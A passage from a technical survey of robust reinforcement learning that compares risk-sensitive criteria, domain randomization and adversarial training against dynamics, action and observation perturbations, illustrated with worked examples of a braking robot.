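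With η = 10 and scattered spots, runs with 15 or more slips have a total probability of about 0.073. The opponent raises this to 0.73 and gives the remaining 0.27 to runs with exactly 14 slips, so the expected loss becomes 15.5, as in the table. If the opponent instead forces a slip on the first step, it uses its whole budget to raise that step's slip probability from 0.1 to 1. The other 99 steps keep their original probabilities, and the expected loss is only 10.9. On the unknown floor, the same budget lets the opponent make the floor wet for certain, and the loss is 100.

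The result holds under several conditions:

- The run has a finite number of steps, and the nominal kernel is known.
- The budget applies to the whole run. An opponent with a fresh budget at each step would be much stronger.
- The opponent can only rescale probabilities. It cannot cause a transition to which the nominal model gives probability zero.
- The opponent may need to know the history of the run. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending on the current and next state, but Grand-Clément notes that the equivalent kernels must in general depend on the whole history.

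The third condition limits what CVaR can protect against. For example, the braking robot's dry-floor model gave probability zero to the speed that one step of braking on the wet floor produces, so even a policy with an excellent CVaR under that model has no guarantee on the wet floor. To get one, the designer would have to include some chance of poor grip in the nominal model.

Finding the policy with the best CVaR is also harder than evaluating a given policy. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the usual Bellman recursion fails because how much risk to take now can depend on past losses. Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion that carries the current risk level as an extra state variable, but Petrik's slides describe this kind of decomposition as optimal only for value at risk, a percentile of the return. This does not affect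 the budget result, which does not depend on the recursion.

### Risk measured at every step

Another way to restore the recursion is to apply CVaR at each step to the remaining loss, working backwards from the end of the run. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, showed that this is equivalent to a robust MDP in which the opponent may multiply any transition probability by up to 1/α at every step, so both problems have the same best action in every state. The theorem assumes a finite horizon and a cost determined by the state and action. The walking robot meets these assumptions if "slipped" counts as a state.

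At α = 0.1, this opponent can raise the slip probability from 0.1 to 1 at every step, so the loss with scattered spots is 100, compared with a CVaR of 15.5 for the whole run. Even at α = 0.5, the step-by-step measure gives 20, compared with about 12.4 for the whole run. Chow and colleagues call the step-by-step measure very conservative for this reason.

The step-by-step score also depends on when information arrives. Suppose a single draw at the end of the run decided the number of slips, with the same binomial probabilities. The loss would have the same distribution, but the score at α = 0.1 would be 15.5 instead of 100. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the exponential criterion is the only one that both allows a recursion and depends only on the distribution of the return. Expected return and the strict worst case are its two extremes.

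Osogami's other main result covers this criterion. Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the worst value of

E_q[loss] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p),

where p is the nominal model and q is the opponent's. This opponent has no fixed budget. It pays a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the models. (Osogami's paper prints the weight as β where it should be 1/β. Grand-Clément gives the correct form.)

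With β = 0.1 and scattered spots, the opponent raises the slip probability only from 0.1 to 0.109. The expected loss rises to 10.9, and subtracting a penalty of about 0.5 gives the 10.5 in the table. On the unknown floor, the opponent raises the probability of a wet floor from 0.1 to 0.9996. The expected loss is then almost 100, and subtracting a penalty of 23 gives 77. The opponent can do serious harm on the unknown floor by distorting a single draw, instead of the 100 separate draws it would have to distort with scattered spots.

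The formula also bounds the expected loss under any particular model error. If the true slip probability is 0.2, the KL divergence over 100 steps is about 4.4. With β = 1, the criterion is 15.9 under the nominal model, so the expected loss can be at most 15.9 + 4.4 = 20.3. The actual expected loss is 20. With β = 0.1, the bound still holds but is much looser, at 54.9.

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, reports that Bäuerle and Glauner extended the equivalence in 2022 to spectral risk measures, a family that includes CVaR. Random slips and an unknown floor are still different problems, but these results show that one calculation can sometimes solve both, provided the designer chooses the risk level or the budget to suit the expected errors.

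### Random, unknown and adversarial sensor errors

Sensor errors divide in the same way. The robot that brakes at 0.8 m hit the wall when every reading was 0.4 m too long. Suppose instead that each reading has a 0.1 chance of being 0.4 m too long, independently of the others. The robot has 0.3 m to spare, and each false reading costs it at most 0.1 m. It also brakes correctly once it is within 0.4 m of the wall, because even a false reading is then 0.8 m or less. A crash requires four false readings before the second correct one, counting from the 0.8 m mark. The probability is

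0.1⁴ + 4 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00046,

or about one stop in 2,200.

If the sensor instead has a 0.1 chance of a permanent calibration error of 0.4 m, the robot crashes at the first stop with probability 0.1, and a robot with the faulty sensor crashes at every stop. If an attacker can feed the sensor false signals that add 0.4 m to any reading, the robot always crashes.

The remedies also differ. Combining several readings reduces random errors, as in the POMDP belief update. If that update treats the readings as independent, it fails on a calibration error, as it did with the stuck sensor. The robot can find the calibration error by measuring one known distance, then subtract it from every later reading. It can also treat the unknown offset as part of the POMDP's hidden state and estimate it during the run. Calibration does not stop a spoofer, who can leave the readings unaltered until calibration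 is over. Against a spoofer, the designer needs a policy that tolerates every reading in B(s), as in the SA-MDP, or a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

Where an error enters the loop and what kind of uncertainty it involves are therefore separate questions. Together they give six cases:

| | Error in the observation | Error in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Random, with known probabilities** | Independent reading errors. Maximize expected or risk-sensitive return in a POMDP. | Scattered slick spots. Maximize expected or risk-sensitive return in an MDP. |
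| **Unknown but fixed** | A calibration error. Calibrate, learn the offset, or use a Bayesian or percentile criterion. | A floor that may be wet. Test it, adapt, or use a Bayesian or percentile criterion. |
| **Adversarial** | A spoofed rangefinder. Maximize the worst-case return over B(s). | An opponent that causes slips. Maximize the worst-case return over its possible moves. |

The SA-MDP belongs in the bottom left cell. Work on an uncertain friction coefficient belongs in the middle right cell, even when it uses a worst-case calculation. A policy trained against an observation adversary and one trained for unknown friction are therefore prepared for errors that differ in both location and kind. If one policy does better, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

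## Training in randomized and adversarial simulators

Robot builders usually deal with an unknown but fixed quantity, such as a floor's friction, by training on many values of it. This method, domain randomization, needs only small changes to an ordinary training program:

1. Choose the simulator parameters that may be wrong, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and give each one a range.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and keep it until the episode ends.
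3. Run the policy in that simulator without giving it the values.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over all episodes.

Engineers normally calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that the randomization ranges are likely to cover the real values (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*).

If ξ stands for the drawn parameters, ρ for their distribution and P_ξ for the resulting kernel, domain randomization solves

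max over π of E_{ξ∼ρ} [ E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π, P_ξ] ].

The robust MDP objective given earlier has a minimum in place of the outer average:

max over π of min over P in U of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π, P].

Maximizing the average return requires a distribution over simulator parameters, while maximizing the minimum return requires only a set of them. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that randomization fixes one transition kernel for the whole episode, whereas a rectangular uncertainty set allows a different worst case for every state and action. The rectangular adversary is therefore stronger, and it can make the floor slippery wherever the robot needs grip, even if no real floor is like that.

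### Two floors and two policies

The fast braking policy earned 10 on a dry floor and −100 on a wet one, and the slow policy earned 4 on both. If a share p of the training episodes has a wet floor, the fast policy averages 10 − 110p, which is more than 4 when p is below about 5.5%. Domain randomization therefore favors the fast policy if the designer makes the floor wet in 5% of episodes, and the slow policy at 10%. The robust objective favors the slow policy whenever the wet floor is in the uncertainty set, however rare it is.

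The share p is a design choice and need not match the real frequency of wet floors. Oversampling wet floors makes the policy more cautious without requiring a worst-case calculation.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained over a wide range of dynamics may behave cautiously even on the nominal robot and lose precision. It recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical and randomizing what remains uncertain. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomization to training with four increasingly wide levels of it, and found that the best level depended on both the task and the learning algorithm.

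### Recognizing the floor during a run

The fast and slow policies each apply one rule to both floors, so a policy with memory can do better. Suppose the robot taps its brakes for one step when it is 3 m from the wall. Its speed falls from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s on a dry floor and to 1.9 m/s on a wet one. The robot remembers the drop and later starts its final braking at 0.5 m if the floor is dry and at 1 m if it is wet. If the delay from the tap lowers the score by half a point, the robot scores 9.5 on either floor. When 5% of floors are wet, this policy beats both the fast and slow policies on average and in the worst case.

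Nobody has to program the tap, because a recurrent network can raise its average return by using early transitions to predict later ones. Chen and colleagues model domain randomization as a latent MDP, in which one MDP is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the agent never observes which. A latent MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part, the identity of the drawn MDP, stays fixed throughout the episode.

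### Floors outside the training range

Now suppose the robot meets ice, on which it can brake at only 1 m/s², after training on floors that allow between 2 and 4 m/s². The tap lowers its speed to 1.95 m/s. This result never occurred in training, so the training objective does not constrain what the network does next. If the robot treats the ice like the wettest floor it trained on, it starts braking 1 m from the wall. It needs 1.9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

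Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, measured how leaving ice out of training affects driving policies. They trained the policies in fast, learned copies of a detailed car simulator, then tested them in the original simulator on a 2.765 km race track with seven ice patches. The table gives the share of the track that each policy completed before losing control, averaged over ten runs.

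| Learned simulator | Trained on asphalt | Trained on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model with a learned correction | 40.4% | 83.4% |
| Transformer (a neural network with no built-in physics) | 19.0% | 58.7% |

The standard deviations are between 12 and 22 percentage points, but the gain from including ice is large in both rows. The experiments did not use a real car.

These policies had no memory, but they observed the car's sideways speed and rate of turn, which change when the tyres slide, so the current state already contained some information about the surface. Adding a label for the true surface made performance worse, lowering the 83.4% to 28.8% and the 58.7% to 53.5%. Correct extra information cannot hurt an optimal policy in an accurate simulator. According to the paper, the labelled policies came to rely on how the learned simulator behaved on each surface, including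 its errors.

### An opponent that pushes

Randomization covers only the parameters that designers choose to vary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this limitation by treating every modelling error as an extra force. Their method, RARL, trains a second agent that pushes on chosen points of the robot's body and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. On the one-legged Hopper, the adversary learned to push horizontally while the foot was in the air and to reduce friction while it was on the ground.

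The experiments used five simulated tasks. The researchers trained each policy with one mass and one friction coefficient and then changed these values at test time. Returns fell less for RARL than for standard training when the mass or the friction changed, and RARL did better for most combinations of the two on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The paper presents these results only as graphs. It does give figures for the best policies without any disturbance:

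| Task | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL thus lost almost no performance in the unchanged simulator and sometimes improved it. But the only baseline was training without any disturbance, so the experiments cannot show whether training against a learned opponent works better than training with random pushes or random masses.

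Pinto and colleagues present the adversary as a way of sampling the worst percentile of runs, using its maximum force in place of the percentile. The connection is intuitive, not exact, because the CVaR result described earlier gives the opponent one budget for the whole run, while RARL limits its force separately at each step. An adversary that is too strong can also make the task impossible, so the robot learns nothing.

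RARL needs a simulator that accepts outside forces. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) removed that requirement by learning a model of the environment and a pessimistic variant of it for training. Its results often fell between those of non-robust methods and RARL.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, lets the opponent change each transition within a KL budget ε. Searching over all such kernels is impractical, but the worst expected value equals the solution of a problem with one unknown number, η:

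min over P with KL(P‖P̂) ≤ ε of E_P[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E_P̂[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η },

where P̂ is the nominal kernel and V the value of the next state. Suppose the next state is worth 0 after a slip, which has probability 0.1, and 10 otherwise. A budget of 0.044 allows the opponent to double the slip probability, which lowers the expected value from 9 to 8. The right-hand side also gives 8, at η = 0.081. RAPO trains a small network to predict η, which speeds up the search.

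Like the CVaR opponent, this one cannot cause outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, so it has no effect in deterministic simulators, which include most physics simulators. RAPO avoids this problem by mixing simulators with different physical parameters and giving more weight to those where the policy does badly. The weight of simulator k is proportional to its original weight times exp(−βhₖ), where hₖ is the policy's estimated value there. If two simulators with different floors start with equal weights and have values of 10 and 5, β = 0.2 raises the weight of the worse one to 73%.

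On Walker2d, the researchers scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. RAPO roughly matched standard PPO within 20% of nominal and lost less return beyond that. They also simulated a quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. To test outside the training range, they doubled the maximum load, cable length and strength of random disturbances.

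| Method | Crashes outside range | Tracking error outside range (cm) | Tracking error within range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst simulators drawn) | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Domain randomization increased tracking error by 0.3 cm within the range and prevented many of the crashes outside it. RAPO did better still, though the numbers should be treated with some caution. The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, so each method's average covers a different set of flights. The crash rates of 12% and 16% are impossible if they come from 20 episodes, as reported, because each crash would count for 5%.

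### Robustness added after training

All these methods fix the degree of caution during training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead adds caution while a trained policy is running. The controller needs a learned model of the environment and a learned value function. At every step, it tries sequences of actions in the model. After each predicted transition, it shifts the predicted state, by up to a fixed distance, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value. It then chooses the action that does best despite these shifts.

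Because the limit is a distance, a shift can reach an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability. For example, if the model predicts 1.8 m/s after one step of braking, the controller can plan for 1.9 m/s.

Planning with a learned model can also lead the controller into situations where the model is wrong, so the controller keeps several models and stops looking ahead when they disagree too much. Without this check, it did worse than the original policy on Reacher, a simulated arm.

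Returns fell less with the check than with the original policy when the researchers changed Reacher's damping or gear ratio, or Hopper's torso mass or friction. On Reacher, planning without the pessimistic shifts produced a significant part of the gain. An operator can adjust the size of the shifts without retraining, but shifts that were too large reduced performance on Hopper.

With the extra planning, each decision on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on the graphics processors tested. These timings used a lookahead of 20 steps, although the listed settings for the task use 40. That would be too slow for the braking robot, which acts every 0.05 seconds. The method also has no formal guarantee, partly because its value function assumes nominal dynamics.

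### Randomized sensors

"Domain randomization" often covers observations as well as dynamics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* lists sensor bias, sensor noise and observation delay among the common choices, along with mass, friction and motor strength. Chen and colleagues mention a robot hand whose designers randomized both friction and the appearance of objects.

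A delay acts like a false reading. At 2 m/s, a rangefinder that reports 0.1 seconds late overstates a braking robot's remaining distance by 0.2 m. The averaging formula stays the same if ξ includes such errors, but each draw of ξ now gives a POMDP instead of an MDP. Memory may also help less, because a policy can estimate the floor's grip by tapping the brakes but can't detect a constant distance error that way, since the error doesn't affect the changes between readings. Without a landmark at a known distance, the policy has to keep a safety margin.

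When a policy trained this way works on a real robot, its success alone does not show whether randomizing the sensors or randomizing the physics was responsible. Finding out requires an ablation that removes each kind of randomization in turn.

### What an average guarantees

In general, a high average return guarantees nothing useful about one particular environment. Chen and colleagues derive a bound under extra assumptions. A policy's loss on a floor is the best return possible there minus the policy's return. Suppose some policy loses at most C on every floor. The policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average loss, so its average loss is at most C, but all of that loss could come from a single floor. If that floor has a share ν of the training episodes, the loss there can be as large as C/ν.

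The slow braking policy loses 6 on each floor, so C = 6. If the floor is wet in 5% of training episodes, the limit on the wet-floor loss is 6/0.05 = 120. The fast policy has the better average but loses 110 on the wet floor. For a floor that never occurs in training, ν is zero and there is no limit.

For policies with memory, Chen and colleagues obtain a stronger result. If there are finitely many simulators and the real environment is one of them, the loss grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks in long runs. But the proof assumes that the agent can travel from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, which is false for a robot that can break itself beyond repair. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

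For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that its training algorithm keeps the controlled systems stable and lowers the average cost at every iteration. This guarantee covers only training, and the algorithm still optimizes an average cost.

Safety limits show most directly the weakness of training for average performance across simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with a limit on the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. With ordinary domain randomization, the policies met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real machines. The paper's method adds a penalty wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states. Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both machines, in five trials with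 the car and ten with the legged robot.

As and colleagues also prove that the real cost stays within the limit, provided the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality. The required penalty depends on the real dynamics, which are unknown before deployment. Disagreement between simulators is also an imperfect measure of error, because simulators that all omit the same effect can predict the same wrong next state.

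## Rewriting observation and action adversaries as transition uncertainty

Adversaries at different points in the loop can have the same effect. Suppose the braking robot should have slowed down but rolled on at 2 m/s. A false reading may have led the policy to choose to roll, a fault may have replaced the brake command, or the floor may have had no grip. The next state is the same in all three cases. If one adversary can reproduce everything that another can do to the next state and the reward, a guarantee against the first also holds against the second.

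### From actions to transitions

In one of the two action models described earlier, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with some probability, here called α. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, showed that this model is a special case of a robust MDP. If the adversary picks action b in state s with probability π̄(b|s), the agent's action a leads to the next state s' with probability

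(1 − α) P(s'|s,a) + α Σ_b π̄(b|s) P(s'|s,b).

Each possible π̄ gives one kernel, and together these kernels form an uncertainty set. The designer has to choose only α.

The reward changes along with the kernel, becoming (1 − α) r(s,a) + α Σ_b π̄(b|s) r(s,b), with the same π̄. Suppose one harmful action lowers the immediate reward by 5, and another leaves it unchanged but leads to a state worth 5 less. With α = 0.1, the adversary can do 0.5 of damage by choosing either one. If it could take the reward from the first action and the next state from the second, it would do 1.0 of damage, which no real replacement could cause. Tessler and colleagues list the possible kernels and rewards as two separate sets, but in their proof both depend on the same action.

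The worst-case value follows from a modified Bellman equation, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give as

V*(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q*(s,a) + α min over b of Q*(s,b).

Only the first term depends on the agent's choice, and only the second depends on the adversary's. The agent therefore loses nothing by being predictable, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

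That policy can differ from the ordinary optimal one because Q* accounts for future interference. Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge, for a reward of 10, or through a corridor, for a reward of 6. On the ledge, the robot can also step off, for a reward of −100. With α = 0.1, the expected reward on the ledge is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot should take the corridor. The ledge is the better route only if α is below about 3.6%.

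Liu and colleagues also show that learning such a policy takes little more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best worst-case value. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the theoretical minimum for a standard MDP.

### When the best policy is random

In the other action model, the machine carries out the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb. Tessler and colleagues associate this model with a constant opposing force, such as extra weight, and the replacement model with sudden pushes.

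They use a one-state example to show that the averaged model can require a random policy. The agent sends a command between −1 and 1 and earns the square of the command that the machine carries out. If the agent always sends 1, the adversary sends −1 and the reward is (1 − 2α)² for any α up to 0.5. With α = 0.25, that is 0.25. If the agent instead sends 1 or −1 with equal probability and the adversary cannot see which, the expected reward is

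(1 − α)² + α²b²,

which is at least 0.5625 whatever b the adversary chooses. An adversary that saw the command before choosing b could always oppose it, and the reward would fall back to 0.25.

This is also a robust MDP, with kernel P(s'|s, (1 − α)a + αb), but the type of uncertainty set depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's command. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) distinguishes two types of rectangular set. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose a kernel separately for every state and action, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In an s-rectangular set, the choices in different states are independent, but the effects of different actions in the same state may be linked. An adversary that sees the command can pick a different b for each one, which gives an sa-rectangular set.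 An adversary that does not see it must use the same b against every command, which gives an s-rectangular set and can make randomizing worthwhile.

Tessler and colleagues trained policies in both models on MuJoCo tasks and tested them with altered body masses and random action noise. In most tasks, both methods beat the standard algorithm, even without disturbance. On InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, the replacement model did worse. The researchers suggest that the adversary may have been too strong, or that the settings, tuned on Hopper, did not suit the task.

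### From observations to transitions, one policy at a time

An observation adversary changes the next state only by changing the action. If it shows ŝ when the true state is s, the policy draws its action from π(·|ŝ), and the next state is s' with probability

Σₐ π(a|ŝ) P(s'|s,a).

For a fixed policy, the adversary therefore chooses among a set of next-state distributions, one for each ŝ in B(s). These distributions are the transition probabilities of the adversary's MDP. Several actions can lead to the same next state, so Zhang and colleagues define the reward for a transition in this MDP as an average over the actions that could have caused it, weighted by the probability that each one did. A large penalty keeps the adversary from choosing states outside B(s).

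Evaluating a policy in a robust MDP has the same structure as evaluating it in an SA-MDP. In Grand-Clément and colleagues' equations for s-rectangular sets, an opponent picks a transition kernel in each state to minimize the policy's average reward plus the discounted future value. In an SA-MDP, the opponent picks a false state instead. Because B(s) limits this choice separately in each state, the resulting set of kernels is also rectangular.

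A calibration error that adds the same offset to every reading does not fit this structure, because the offset in one state determines the offset in all the others. Allowing a different offset in each state gives a valid but pessimistic bound. With a single unknown offset, the designer can avoid this pessimism by evaluating the policy separately for each plausible value.

The observation adversary's influence on the action depends on the state. In the earlier calculation, the braking robot had a 0.046% chance of crashing when each reading had a 0.1 chance of being 0.4 m too long. If instead the sensor works but each brake command has a 0.1 chance of failing, leaving the robot to roll for that step, the robot crashes in about 0.6% of stops. A false reading is harmless within 0.4 m of the wall because the robot brakes anyway, but a failed command increases the stopping distance at any point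 before the robot stops.

### Why one uncertainty set cannot serve every policy

The set of next-state distributions Σₐ π(a|ŝ) P(s'|s,a) depends on π. It contains a single distribution per state if the policy ignores its observations, and it can be large if the policy reacts strongly to small changes in them.

The three-state ring shows that no fixed uncertainty set can replace the observation adversary. Two policies start in S₂. The first always stays, while the second moves on when shown S₁ and stays when shown S₂ or S₃. Under attack, the first policy has a value of 100 and the second has a value of 0.

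Suppose some fixed set of kernels and rewards gave both policies their values under attack. The first policy earns 100 only if it receives the full reward of 1 at every step under every kernel in the set. None of these kernels can take it from S₂ or S₃ to S₁, because staying in S₁ is worth 0. The second policy also stays in S₂ and S₃, so it would follow the same path and earn 100. But its value under attack is 0, so no such set exists, rectangular or not.

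Recomputing the set after each policy update does not solve the problem. The observation adversary has no effect on the policy that tosses a coin in every state, so that policy's set contains only the nominal kernel. The optimal policy for that kernel has value 0 under attack, compared with 50 for the coin-tossing policy. A standard robust MDP avoids this problem because its uncertainty set stays fixed as the policy changes. If the set is also compact, convex and s-rectangular, one policy is best from every starting state, which is not guaranteed in an SA-MDP.

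### Small distances and large takeovers

An observation attack that changes the action probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.1 cannot always be treated as an action attack with α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues prove the converse, that replacing the action with probability α changes the policy's action distribution by at most α in total variation distance.

To write π(·|ŝ) as a mixture of (1 − α) π(·|s) and some adversary policy, each action must keep at least a share 1 − α of its original probability. The smallest α that works is therefore

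α = 1 − min over a of π(a|ŝ)/π(a|s),

where the minimum covers actions that have positive probability in the true state. The table gives some values for a policy with two actions.

| Action probabilities in the true state | Action probabilities for the shown state | Total variation distance | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
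| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the false reading eliminates an action that the policy would otherwise take 10% of the time. An adversary that replaces each action with probability α < 1 cannot do this, because the rare action always keeps some of its probability. With α = 1 the adversary controls every action, so the guarantee does not depend on the agent's own policy.

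The difference matters when the rare action is important. Suppose a robot is stuck in a corner and receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it gets out. Driving forwards does nothing, while reversing frees it. The policy reverses with probability 0.1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the expected discounted penalty is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2. If an adversary replaces 10% of the actions with driving forwards, the probability of reversing falls to 0.09 and the penalty rises to about 10.1. A false reading that stops the policy from ever reversing also keeps the action distribution within 0.1 of the original in total variation distance, but the robot stays stuck and the penalty is 100.

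The mixture form is even less useful for the normally distributed motor commands that PPO uses. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives a total variation distance of about 0.08. But far out in one tail, the ratio of the shifted density to the original approaches zero, so the smallest α is 1. Any shift, however small, has the same result unless the machine's limits cut off the tails.

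If a false reading changes the action probabilities by at most β in total variation, it also changes the policy's average next-state distribution by at most β, because the same kernel applies to both sets of actions. For a fixed policy, a designer can therefore cover the attack with a ball of radius β around the average distribution under true readings. This ball is usually too large. With β = 0.1, it lets the adversary send the robot in the corner to the bottom of a staircase on the far side of the building with probability 0.1, even though no action leads there.

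The ball also has to be drawn around the transition kernel averaged over actions. If a designer instead limits the change in the kernel for each action separately, a small limit may not cover the attack. In the corner example, representing the false reading as a change in dynamics means making the reverse command drive forwards. This moves the outcome of reversing by a total variation distance of 1, even though the average over both commands moves by only 0.1.

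### Dynamics changes that actions cannot imitate

Conversely, a change in dynamics can be rewritten as a change in actions only if the new next-state distribution is a mixture of the distributions that the available actions produce under the nominal kernel. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, noting that choosing a single α is convenient but that the resulting set does not include every worst-case perturbation.

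A weakened motor meets the condition if the agent can choose any torque between −1 and 1. At half strength, a command of 1 has the effect that a command of 0.5 had before. In the averaged model, an adversary with α = 0.25 can produce this effect by always sending the opposite of the agent's command, as in the earlier example of throttle mixed into the brake command. A motor that has become 20% stronger does not meet the condition at full power, because a command of 1 then has the effect that a command of 1.2 would have had before, which is outside the allowed range.

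The replacement model represents a weak motor less exactly. Suppose the braking robot can only roll or brake fully, and an adversary replaces half of its brake commands with rolling. The average deceleration per step is then 2 m/s², the same as on the wet floor. But the stopping distance from 2 m/s becomes random, with a mean of 1.05 m and a standard deviation of 0.28 m, whereas on the wet floor it is always 1 m. A robot that starts braking 0.8 m from the wall always crashes on the wet floor but sometimes stops in time when the adversary interferes.

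A change in gravity can fall outside the set. One example is a cart on a rail that carries a light pole with a heavy ball on top. A motor pushes the cart, but the hinge at the base of the pole has no motor. For small angles, the ball's sideways acceleration is about gθ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the pole's angle in radians. Pushing the cart harder changes how fast the pole turns, but not the ball's acceleration at a given angle. At 0.1 radians, that acceleration is about 0.98 m/s² for every command. If gravity were 20% stronger, it would be about 1.18 m/s², which no command or mixture of commands can produce under normal gravity.

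An observation adversary is even more restricted. It can reproduce the new dynamics only if the policy chooses the right action, or the right mixture of actions, when it sees one of the states in B(s). A reading that is 0.4 m too long can make the robot roll at 0.8 m from the wall but not at 0.3 m, so it cannot imitate a floor that is still wet at 0.3 m.

Training the policy to react less to false readings shrinks the set further, but the smaller set gives no information about how the policy performs when the floor changes. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare standard and adversarial training. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and decides before the dynamics change, so a smooth response to observations does not guarantee robustness to the change.

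### The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study all these attacks in one model. Within each time step, an attacker may change the true state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order. Each change must come from an allowed set. For example, a false image may have to resemble the real one. Changing the true state is a form of dynamics error, because it changes where the previous transition ended.

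If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP with four decisions per step. The MDP's state starts as the true state, and the observation, the action and the reward are added to it in turn. The attacker collects its own reward only after the fourth decision, so McMahan and colleagues use a discount factor of γ^(1/4) per decision. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.9975, which compounds to 0.99 over a full step.

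The new MDP is only polynomially larger than the original one if rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them. Standard planning methods can therefore find the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker that does not know the policy or the environment can learn the attack by interacting with them. Giving the agent a limited memory does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker can include the contents of that memory in its own state.

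### Why defending can be much harder

The agent has to choose its policy before it knows the attack. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value under the attacker's best response.

If the attacker can change observations, finding an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, including when both sides use only the current observation. Even if the agent knew the attack, it would still face a POMDP, and finding a near-optimal memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard.

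Without observation attacks, the problem can become much easier. Suppose the agent sees the true state, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the attacker can change only the action, to something in an allowed set B(s,a). If the attacker simply wants to minimize the agent's reward, the agent can work backwards from the last step using

V_h(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(s,a) of [ r(s,a†) + E V_{h+1}(s') ],

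where h is the current step and a† is the action carried out. McMahan and colleagues extend this method to attacks on the true state and the reward, and to attackers with goals of their own. The defence takes polynomial time to compute, again with the condition on rewards.

The difference comes from what the agent and the attacker know when they act. When the agent sees the true state, it can choose the best action there without considering what it would do elsewhere, and the attacker responds after seeing that action. Both know the state, so the game can be solved one state at a time. When the attacker controls the observation, several true states can produce the same reading, and the agent must respond to all of them in the same way. In the ring, whatever the agent does when shown S₁ must serve for S₁, S₂ and S₃. A choice that helps in one state can hurt in another, so the states cannot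 be solved separately.

The order of moves also determines whether randomizing helps. The observation adversary chooses a false state before the policy draws its action, so in the ring it cannot exploit the result of a coin toss, and the coin-tossing policy has a value of 50. An action adversary that could replace every action after the toss would always select the unrewarded one, and the same policy would have a value of 0. McMahan and colleagues note that when the attacker sees the chosen action, neither the attacker nor the agent needs to randomize.

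NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some observation attacks are easy to defend against. In the ISA-MDP, for example, the ordinary optimal policy is already the best defence.

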